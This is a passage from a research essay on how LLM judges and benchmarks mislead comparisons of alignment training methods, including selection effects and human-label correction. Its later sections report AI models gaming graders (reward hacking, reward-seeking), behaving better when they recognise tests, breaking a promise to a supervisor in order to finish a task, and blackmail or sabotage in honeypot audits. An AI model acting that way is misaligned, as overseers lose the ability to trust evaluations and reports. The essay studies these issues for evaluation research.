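| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Every judge's ranking of the models by style exactly matched its overall ranking. The instructions did not say which criterion mattered most, so the researchers conclude that judges favour style and completeness by default. They think this explains how a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters could rank above a version of GPT-4. The fine-tuned model's answers were wordy, didactic and blandly polite, and the researchers call the result "stylistic reward hacking".

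These correlations don't establish that style caused the verdicts. The same judge gave all the scores in one reply, scoring style last, just before the overall verdict. The judge may have formed a general impression and repeated it under several headings. The instructions defined good style as varied and creative, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries, so it is odd that a bland and wordy model would score well on it.

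The paper's factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could account for many scores, also suggests that the judge's scores partly reflect a general impression of the response. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, the scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on a single quantity, with weights of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, so the judge hardly separated good style from correct content. The safety scores were almost unrelated to the others.

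The models also differed greatly in ability, and in such a group the models that write better usually make fewer mistakes too. This can produce high correlations whatever qualities the judge's ratings reflect.

### Wrong facts and sarcasm

An experiment by Feuer and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They took the answers of their strongest model, the Magpie model after DPO, changed all of them in one respect, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The loss is the percentage by which the model's score fell.

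| Change to every answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording with few synonyms | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude tone | 96% |

If the original win rate were 40%, the false facts would lower it to about 35% and the sarcasm to under 2%. The researchers object that a wrong answer violates honesty, whereas sarcasm is only a minor failure of helpfulness.

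The comparison is not quite fair, because the changes differ in size. In the published example, the original answer is a long guide to building a chatbot. The wrong version reverses only one sentence, to recommend formatting the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version rewrites nearly every sentence, following a prompt that asked for jeering and encouraged annoying the reader. Like the judge, people might reject the sarcastic version far more often than the wrong one. No people were asked to compare them, so the experiment cannot show that the judge differs from human voters. The loss from compression is also hard to interpret, since it combines length bias with the removal of useful detail.

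The 13% loss could mean that GPT-4o-mini detected the errors but gave them little weight, or that it missed many of them. If it missed them, a better judge would solve much of the problem. Judges have since become much better at spotting errors on JudgeBench, so current ones would probably penalize the same errors more. If GPT-4o-mini detected the errors but gave more weight to tone, it would need different instructions or a separate score for correctness.

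To make another model's answers look more authoritative, the researchers added genuine references to them. The score GPT-4o-mini gave that model fell by about half, and its judgments often described the citations as unnecessary.

### Problems with the answer keys

World knowledge is a poor stand-in for honesty. Feuer and colleagues rightly argue that a model cannot tell the truth without knowing it, but a model can also know the truth and say something else. The MASK benchmark tests for this by pressuring a model to state what it otherwise treats as false. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used MASK while training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b towards a written character in several stages. The model lied less on factual questions after the stages that used documents and example answers, but its lie rate returned close to the original level after reinforcement learning. A test of world knowledge could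 easily miss such a change, because a model can become less honest without forgetting anything.

The world-knowledge score also includes programming, mathematics and logic puzzles, so it partly measures ability. The safety score may depend heavily on BBQ, a test of social bias that supplies 45% of its questions. The score's margin of error is consistent with a calculation in which all questions count equally. If they do, a model could gain several points mainly by giving less stereotyped answers.

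Scores on tests with answer keys also depend on settings. For one Mistral model, a different chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's) lowered the average LiveBench score from 14.1 to 3.8. A Llama-3-8B model's average ranged from 16.6 to 19.5 depending on how it chose its words. That 2.9-point range is larger than the 1.8 points that two of the models lost in knowledge after DPO. But LiveBench supplies only a small part of SOS-Bench, and all three models lost knowledge, so chance differences in settings are not a very convincing explanation for the whole loss.

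For judged scores, Feuer and colleagues used only Arena-Hard, with judges from 2023 and 2024, and they warn against assuming that every judged benchmark has the same biases. Still, their data show that a training method can greatly raise a judged score without a matching gain on tests of knowledge or instruction following.

### A comparison without a judge

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods without using a judge. Li did about 240 training runs on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with the same software, data and optimiser throughout. The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with known answers. Preference optimisation used pairs of answers that the models had written to GSM8K's training problems, while SFT used the dataset's own solutions.

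One part of the study compared DPO with 19 variants, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs per method. DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average. ORPO did best with 53.9%, but its lead was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about one would look significant by chance, so Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026, and ORPO's was 0.013. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. A variant listed as AlphaPO came second to last with 41.7%.

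Five runs per method are too few to establish Li's conclusion that changing the loss function brings negligible gains. DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. If another method varied as much, it would have to lead by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold, so real improvements of 3 or 4 points would usually go undetected. Li's statement that the design can reliably detect differences of 1 point is inconsistent with these numbers.

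The variation in accuracy between runs is puzzling. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods reached exactly the same final loss in all five runs because of a fault in how the software shuffled the data. Identical models should give identical answers in this test, yet every method's accuracy varied.

### What one model size can show

The other main part of Li's study compared methods across four model sizes. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. Li normally required the final answer in a set format, but the last column uses a looser rule that requires only the correct number.

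| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO was the worst of the five methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. SFT fell from first at 1.5B to last at 7B. The comparison used no judge, so judge error cannot explain these reversals. If the methods really behave this way, even a perfect judge would pick different winners at different sizes.

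Much of SimPO's rise, however, comes from the format of its answers. Under the looser rule, it is fourth at 7B and DPO is first. (The looser rule can give a lower score because it sometimes picks out the wrong number.) SFT falls from first to last under both rules. Format also explains the low scores at 3B, where the starting model solved 62.9% of the problems by the looser rule but seldom wrote the answer as required. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B under the stricter rule is only 2 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1 point.

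SimPO's settings may have caused some of its trouble at small sizes. Li set β to 0.1, a common value for DPO, and the margin γ to 0.5. SimPO multiplies the average log-probability per token by β, so the winner's typical token would have to be about 150 times as probable as the loser's to reach this margin. Meng and colleagues used β values of 2 or more. These fixed settings don't explain why SimPO did so well at 7B, but they make the small-scale results a poor test of the method as its inventors proposed it.

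Li also trained the 7B models differently, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. At 3B, LoRA and full training gave similar results, so LoRA probably did not cause the reversal. Nobody ran full training at 7B to confirm this.

The study has little to do with most of what people mean by alignment. It tested one model family, up to 7 billion parameters, mainly on school mathematics, using preferences that did not come from people. Models trained with two different methods could solve equally many problems and still differ in how often they deceive or help with something dangerous. Even within mathematics, the ranking did not carry over to MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, where five of the 1.5B models scored within 0.54 points of each other, less than the standard error of a single score.

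Despite these flaws, the size results are a serious warning for method papers. The AlphaPO comparison used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one size from each family. Its win rates can support a claim about models of roughly that size, trained on that kind of data. Extending the claim to a 70-billion-parameter model assumes that the ranking stays the same, which Li's results give a reason to doubt. Li advises testing at the size one intends to use. When that is too expensive, results at two or three smaller sizes would at least show whether the lead grows, shrinks or reverses as models get larger.

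### Grading a named misbehaviour

Many failures that alignment training should prevent, such as an agent misleading its user late in a long task, can't be checked against an answer key. A judge can still look for one particular failure, which is a narrower task than deciding which answer is better. Narrow questions are not always easy, though. In the study of chatbot responses to users with signs of psychosis, agreement between model and human judgments varied widely by criterion.

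Anthropic released a tool for this kind of test, called Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a plain-language description of a situation to explore, and the first release included 111 of these. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model can use. If the conversation isn't producing anything useful, the auditor can go back and try a different approach. A judge reads the whole transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception, flattery or seeking power. Anthropic calls its first results for 14 models "very provisional" and recommends reading transcripts as well as scores. It has since used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

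*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model misbehaved in "honeypots". These are fictional situations in which the model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with examples of good behaviour | 15% |
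| Similar honeypots, with examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples, nearly three times as many | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

By this measure, the last two methods are equally good. But training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit with other scenarios. The advice data gave the best overall result in that audit, and the dataset was about 28 times smaller. If the researchers had looked only at the honeypots, they could have chosen a method that mostly taught the model to pass that test. Naming the misbehaviour makes the judge's task clearer, but the scenarios may still not represent the behaviour in general.

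Chen, Wen and Kirchner took this concern into account in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training). The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. The researchers then chose a method using a benchmark the agents had never seen, and ran a final test with Petri. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and in Petri for almost every failure and conversation length. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

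Despite these gains, all ten chosen methods lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Five of them lowered it by 9.5 to 12 points. A judge of misbehaviour would not detect these drops. The researchers had a rule to reject methods that damaged other abilities, but with 200 test prompts it could only detect drops of at least about 11 to 13 points. A method can therefore win on safety partly by making the model less useful, much as DPO won on Arena-Hard while losing knowledge.

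Audits also struggle to separate similar methods. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared ways of filtering harmful examples out of training data, with GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge and 1,500 audits for each version of the data. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average scores were:

| Training data | Average concern score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.82 |
| Filtered by the paper's forecasting method | 2.91 |
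| Filtered by a classifier | 2.94 |
| Unfiltered | 2.95 |
| Random half | 3.04 |

The paper claims only that its method beat the random half, not that filtering was better than using the data unfiltered. So even 1,500 long conversations per method may not be enough to tell methods apart when they differ as little as most DPO variants do.

### Checking transcript judges against people

The fullest check of judges against human scores comes from a related tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), in which a model writes many scenarios for one chosen behaviour and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The team scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared these scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75).

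With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could be from about 0.75 to 0.92. The team had also improved the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably favoured them. Opus agreed with people most on transcripts with very low or very high scores, which is enough to find blatant cases. But a comparison of two fairly good training methods may depend on borderline cases, where agreement was weaker.

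Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues also tested the whole procedure on models with known misbehaviour. They instructed a model to behave in one of ten odd ways, hid the instructions from the auditor and the judge, and compared its scores with those of the same model without the instructions. The scores clearly differed for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the team read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. This check needs few human labels, and researchers could use it before comparing training methods.

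The auditor affects the scores as well as the judge. For one of the odd behaviours, growing more cheerful over the conversation, most auditors produced a difference of about 6 points between the altered and the ordinary model. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the difference was only about 1 point, although the same judge scored all the transcripts. A judge cannot score misbehaviour that the auditor fails to provoke. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in both roles, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the scenarios and the scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors and three judges from different developers, which reduces dependence on any one model.

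### What a judge of outputs cannot see

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. The judge sees only the good behaviour, and even a perfect reading of the transcript would not reveal how the model would have behaved without that suspicion. Some models write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested, and a judge can count those remarks, but the count misses suspicions that a model does not write down.

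When models recognise tests, the worse training method can look better. Suppose two models always behave well in tests they recognise. The model trained with method A would misbehave in 5% of risky situations in real use, but it recognises 80% of tests, so its measured rate is 1%. The model trained with method B would misbehave in only 2% of those situations, but it recognises just 20% of tests, so its measured rate is 1.6%. Method A looks better in the audit, although its model is more than twice as likely to misbehave in real use. Collecting more transcripts would only make this wrong result look more certain.

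Anthropic tried to make Petri's tests harder to recognise by rewriting the scenarios and adding a filter that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. Together, the changes reduced Claude models' spoken suspicion of being tested by a median of 47%. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, which is mildly reassuring. But several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers found in the transcripts that this was partly because the more realistic scenarios hid the opportunity to misbehave so well that some models missed it.

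Anthropic later measured realism by showing a judge a simulated transcript and a real one and asking which was real. When the auditor could use system prompts, tools and code from real deployments, the judge mistook the simulation for the real transcript 32.8% of the time in scenarios about cheating on programming tasks, up from 4.6%. A perfect simulation would reach 50%. In very dramatic scenarios, the situation itself made it clear that this was a test, and adding realistic materials did not help much.

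An audit can also miss rare misbehaviour. Petri 2.0 produced 362 transcripts per model. If none of them contained a certain failure, the true rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 0.8%, at 95% confidence. Two training methods could therefore both score zero even if one method's models fail several times as often in use.

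## Are methods selected for pleasing the judge?

Judged win rates influence which methods researchers finish developing, as well as how the finished methods rank. Researchers who keep whatever scores best with a judge will accumulate features that raise its scores, and only some of those features make answers better.

Methods can be selected for pleasing the judge in three ways. Developers can train a model on a judge's preferences. They can use judged win rates to choose a method's settings or which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to report. Researchers can also write up the methods that win and abandon those that lose. Even someone who tries ten settings in good faith and reports the one with the highest win rate has unintentionally selected for whatever the judge favors, along with quality.

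### How much of the winner's lead is quality?

In all three cases the judged score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people care about. A simple statistical model shows the effect of selecting on a proxy. Suppose a team tries 20 methods, and each method's judged score is its quality plus its judge appeal. Appeal covers everything that raises the score without improving the answers, such as a layout the judge scores highly. Quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 2 for appeal.

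Variances add, so the judged scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears 1.87 × 2.24 = 4.2 points better than the average method. Quality accounts for one fifth of the variance (1 out of 5), so on average it accounts for one fifth of the winner's lead, or about 0.8 points, and appeal accounts for the other 3.3.

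| Methods tried | Winner's apparent gain | Part that is quality | Quality gain from selecting on quality itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

A larger search finds better methods, but the share of the apparent gain that is real stays at one fifth. In about 18% of searches among 20 methods, the winner would be worse than average.

Selecting on the judged score still helps on average in this example, because a method's appeal to the judge doesn't lower its quality. In practice it may. If a confident tone appeals to the judge and also leads a model to hide its doubts, appeal and quality are negatively correlated. With a correlation below −0.5 in this example, the method the judge scores highest would on average be worse than one picked at random.

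The standard deviations are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If they were swapped, four fifths of the lead would be real. But the example isn't wildly pessimistic, since its judge would put about 65% of pairs of methods in the right order. Length-controlled AlpacaEval agreed with Arena voters on about 60% of pairs within 2 points of each other and 76% of pairs within 5 points, though chance errors also lower those percentages.

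Real scores contain luck as well, since a benchmark has a limited number of prompts. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses how far a selected winner's score exceeds its true average. This premium is largest when the candidates are tied and vanishes when one of them dominates, so it is a particular problem for a field that compares many similar methods. Testing the winner on new prompts with the same judge removes the luck, but not any advantage the method gets from appealing to that judge.

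### Training on a judge's preferences

During training, the candidates are single answers instead of methods, and the selection happens thousands of times. Researchers studied this danger before language models became common judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is called over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy score so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though these methods have no separate reward model.

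Developers now often have a language model judge supply the reward directly, scoring each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise,

which is the worked example with noise added. The bias term combines several tendencies, such as favouring long or flattering answers. The paper speaks of reward hacking when training raises the average bias term while the average true reward stays flat or falls. Developers cannot watch for this directly, because they observe only the total.

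How fast a biased feature spreads depends on how common it already is. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model writes several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is how far its reward lies above the group's average, and training makes answers with a high advantage more probable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to describe the result. A behaviour that occurs in a fraction π of the answers, with average advantage Ā, gains

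κη · π · Ā

in log-weight per batch, where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A habit found in 10% of the answers therefore gains ten times as fast as an equally rewarded habit found in 1%. With the constant fitted to a single run, the report's model predicted how much different components of the reward would rise, starting from the SFT checkpoint.

The formula is the same whatever supplies the reward, so answers that suit a judge's quirk can spread as easily as answers that are actually better. The report also shows by derivation that the total reward rises in proportion to how much rewards vary within a group of answers. If the answers to a prompt differ more in appeal than in quality, most of the early gain in reward will come from appeal.

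*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that answers with no content can win positive scores from many strong judges, even when the judges have a reference solution for comparison. Developers can usually spot a failure this blatant, but they would have more trouble noticing a model that answers every question properly and has also drifted towards the judge's taste.

Such drift, like preference leakage, could explain AlpacaFarm's PPO result. The drift can also occur without any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that improve themselves by rewriting prompts and keeping the versions a judge scores highest. One optimiser adopted the wording the judge rewarded and raised its score without improving the substance.

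### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model that overuses bullet points may score well with a judge without having any internal representation of the judge. A more capable model could work out what its grader rewards and produce that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The grader here is any automatic process that scores the model in training or in a test.

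Simply telling a model what the grader likes would be a poor test, because the model may disbelieve the claim or recognise the test. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as fact. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Then both wrote code, and the researchers calculated

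grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't − share when users like them and the grader doesn't.

Setting the grader against another authority rules out some more mundane explanations. For example, if the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would write more of them, and the gap between the copies would be near zero.

The main experiment used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later checkpoints had not just become more obedient in general.

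Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in a test of honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 24% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%.

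The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing tasks didn't make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. The earlier checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents, probably because both sets made honesty more salient.

The researchers also checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports that on short Python tasks, each version's results favoured the authority it had been trained to please. Redwood Research had separately trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for reward, and that training raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86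 points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about judges. The graders in the documents came from training with verifiable rewards, where a program typically checks the result. We don't yet know whether models also learn to track the taste of a judge that compares open-ended answers. The effect may also not generalize to other models. The pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and reports in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate. Olmo's training was probably much lighter than o3's, which might explain the difference.

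Judged comparisons can't detect reward-seeking where it does occur. When the grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty will give the same answers as one that is honest because it expects a reward. A training method that made models better at guessing what graders reward would win on judged benchmarks and in audits, and the transcripts would look fine.

Theory gives some reason to expect more of this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If training covers 100 environments equally, a trick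 that works in only one gets a hundredth of the updates, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can increase reward in all of them.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor.

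If the prediction is right, it complicates the obvious remedy of using varied benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's AI agents needed several benchmarks per failure to find training methods that generalised, presumably because variety makes it harder to exploit the quirks of one benchmark. In reinforcement learning, the same variety might also teach a model to look for the quirks of any grader.

### Choosing settings and checkpoints

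A method that never trains on the judge's preferences can still be fitted to them through the choice of what to report. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) provides unusually clear data on this. Its method, MMPO, raises the total probability of the two answers in a pair, weighted towards the preferred one, and adds a DPO-like term. The paper compares MMPO with DPO and SimPO on models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters.

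They chose settings by reward accuracy, not by the judge's verdicts. Reward accuracy is how often a model's internal score for the preferred answer in a held-out pair exceeds its score for the rejected one. They trained with three values of β for five epochs each (an epoch is one pass over the data), which gave 15 checkpoints per method and model size. They tested each checkpoint on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged its answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts against those of the SFT model it started from. The table compares the checkpoint with the best test accuracy to the one with the best length-controlled win rate.

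| Model | Method | Win rate, best-accuracy checkpoint | Win rate, best-win-rate checkpoint | Accuracy, best-accuracy checkpoint | Accuracy, best-win-rate checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | MMPO | 61.9 | 68.1 | 34.4 | 34.1 |
| | DPO | 6.2 | 16.3 | 33.1 | 32.8 |
| 360M | MMPO | 66.5 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 36.5 |
| | DPO | 57.1 | 71.8 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| 1B | MMPO | 64.0 | 67.3 | 46.7 | 43.9 |
| | DPO | 46.6 | 51.5 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
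| 8B | MMPO | 57.1 | 63.4 | 56.4 | 54.8 |
| | DPO | 64.0 | 64.5 | 59.2 | 57.4 |

At 360M, the leading method depends on how checkpoints are chosen. MMPO leads by 9.4 points with the most accurate checkpoints, while DPO leads by 4.3 with the checkpoints that had the highest win rates with the judges. Across the table, choosing checkpoints by win rate raises win rate by 5.9 points on average and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points.

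Only the size of these changes is informative, since picking the checkpoint with the highest win rate is bound to give a high win rate. A difference of 5.9 points is almost three times the average improvement that Xu, Gaur and colleagues report for recent method papers. Papers that train for a single epoch with one value of β have fewer checkpoints to choose from, so selection can raise their win rates less. The figures also don't prove that the extra win rate comes only from pleasing the judges. Multiple-choice accuracy measures little of what makes an open-ended answer good, so people might also prefer the checkpoints that the judges preferred.

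Some of the added win rate will be luck. If 15 checkpoints were equally good and each raw win rate had an independent error of 1.4 points, the best would appear 2.4 points better than the average. The real figure is lower because the checkpoints share their prompts, but luck could still account for much of a typical published lead.

An uneven search can also favour one method over another. Ahrabian and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers report the best version of their new method after a broad search and compare it with a baseline at default settings. That gives the new method a selection premium and the baseline none. When they searched settings for all the methods, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO had nearly the same average score at their best. In direct comparisons, the best SimPO model beat the best DPO model on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. (A reward model did the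 scoring, so this says nothing about a language model judge in particular.)

Even that search gave the methods unequal numbers of attempts. Besides learning rates and training lengths, it covered five values of β for DPO and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. If these settings made no difference and scores varied only by chance, the best of 24 would on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the best of five. SimPO has one more setting than DPO, so a thorough search will always give it more attempts. But DPO's performance fell sharply from its best run to its 75th-percentile run, while SimPO's and LN-DPO's did not. Comparing only the best runs would miss this difference, and a user who can do only a few runs may do better with SimPO or LN-DPO.

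A narrow hyperparameter search can also weaken a baseline. Najafi and Fyshe could not reproduce SimPO's advantage over DPO, and SimPO's win rate on the 360M model peaked near 41%. Their reported runs used β values of at most 0.5, where Meng and colleagues used 2 or more, and the SimPO loss printed in Najafi and Fyshe's paper lacks the division by length. They may have tested a weak version of SimPO, just as some method papers may have used a weak version of DPO.

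Developers can also overfit the judge itself. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a team revised a judge's prompt until its verdicts exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on a subset of 15 code directories. With the same prompt, the verdicts matched only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories. Researchers who validate a judge on the examples they used to write its prompt would report the higher figure.

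### Publishing only what wins

The best-documented case of selective publication involves human voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined Chatbot Arena, where developers could test unreleased models under code names and publish a score only for the model they released. Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none. Many of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, which competes on Chatbot Arena.

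They ran two experiments on the live site. First they entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Then they entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied, correctly, that the identical models' scores were within each other's confidence intervals. Each score had a margin of around 20 points, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to attribute to chance, and voters probably did prefer one of them.

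How much a developer can gain this way is disputed. The simulated gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants, so its results are not evidence about the real site. In Arena's own analysis, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive after release. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes. A rough calculation gives a similar gain. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would gain about 14 points by luck.

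Arena keeps collecting new votes, which deals well with luck. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard get no new votes and use fixed sets of 805 and 500 prompts, so a method that happened to suit those prompts keeps its advantage for as long as people cite the score.

Arena also argues that any sizeable gain has to come from real improvements to the model, and that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. This holds only if voters' preferences are the same as quality. Among 27 variants, the one with the most appealing style would keep its lead however many new votes came in. Still, the company accepted part of the criticism and announced that when a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

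In one experiment from the dispute, researchers fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested them on Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge. Raising the share from 0% to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that this doesn't show an effect on its human leaderboard, because a language model did the judging. But it does show that training on data resembling the test prompts can more than double a score on a model-judged benchmark. Someone who compared two training methods without keeping the data equal could easily credit the method with that gain.

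Papers on training methods probably go through a similar filter. A researcher tries several loss functions and writes up one, and reviewers want to see it beat DPO. The unsuccessful attempts are like private variants, except that no website records them.

### How much published progress is judge appeal?

Nobody has measured whether methods are selected for pleasing the judge. In the worked example, the share of a winner's lead that comes from real quality depends on how much quality and appeal vary among all the methods people tried, but published papers mostly report the winners. The existing evidence is mixed. When Hu and colleagues matched answers for length, most of DPO's judged gain on the Tülu models remained, so length doesn't explain most of that gain. In Li's comparison, which didn't use a judge, none of 19 variants significantly beat DPO, as one would expect if published improvements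 were mostly appeal or tuning. But that study could easily have missed small gains.

To estimate this effect directly, researchers could take a sample of methods whose papers report a win over DPO, retrain them and DPO with equal tuning, and have people compare the answers. If people preferred the new methods by as much as the judge did, selection for pleasing the judge would not be a serious problem. The votes would be affordable, at around $720 per pair of methods or about $14,400 for 20 pairs, not counting the training runs.

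## What would make a judged comparison trustworthy?

Researchers can have people label a random sample of the prompts and use the judge for the rest. The human labels show how far the judge is off for the two methods being compared, and a simple formula corrects for that error.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Suppose a researcher compares methods A and B directly and wants to know on what share of prompts people prefer A. People label n prompts. The judge decides those n prompts and N further ones. The corrected estimate is

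estimate = H + w × (J_further − J_labelled).

H is the share of labelled prompts on which people preferred A. J_labelled and J_further are the shares of labelled and further prompts on which the judge preferred A. The weight w, from 0 to 1, sets how much the judge's verdicts count. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

For example, say people prefer A on 52% of the labelled prompts, and the judge prefers A on 58% of those prompts and 60% of the further ones. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 52% plus the 2-point difference between the judge's two shares, or 54%. That difference suggests that the labelled prompts suited A slightly less than the others did. The judge's 6-point bias towards A has no effect because it raises both shares. If the labelled prompts are a random sample, the difference between the shares is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased whatever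 errors the judge makes.

The correction can still make the estimate less precise. Its variance is

w²V_J / N + (V_H − 2wC + w²V_J) / n,

where V_H and V_J are the variances of the human labels and the judge's verdicts, and C is their covariance. If people and the judge each prefer A half the time and agree on a share a of prompts, both variances are 0.25 and C is (2a − 1)/4. Take 200 human labels, 805 further prompts and 70% agreement, which is how often GPT-4 agreed with people when it compared DPO with PPO in the DPO paper. C is then 0.10.

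| Weight | Standard error | Human labels that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels only) | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 0.32 | 3.3 points | 229 |
| 1 | 4.3 points | 138 |

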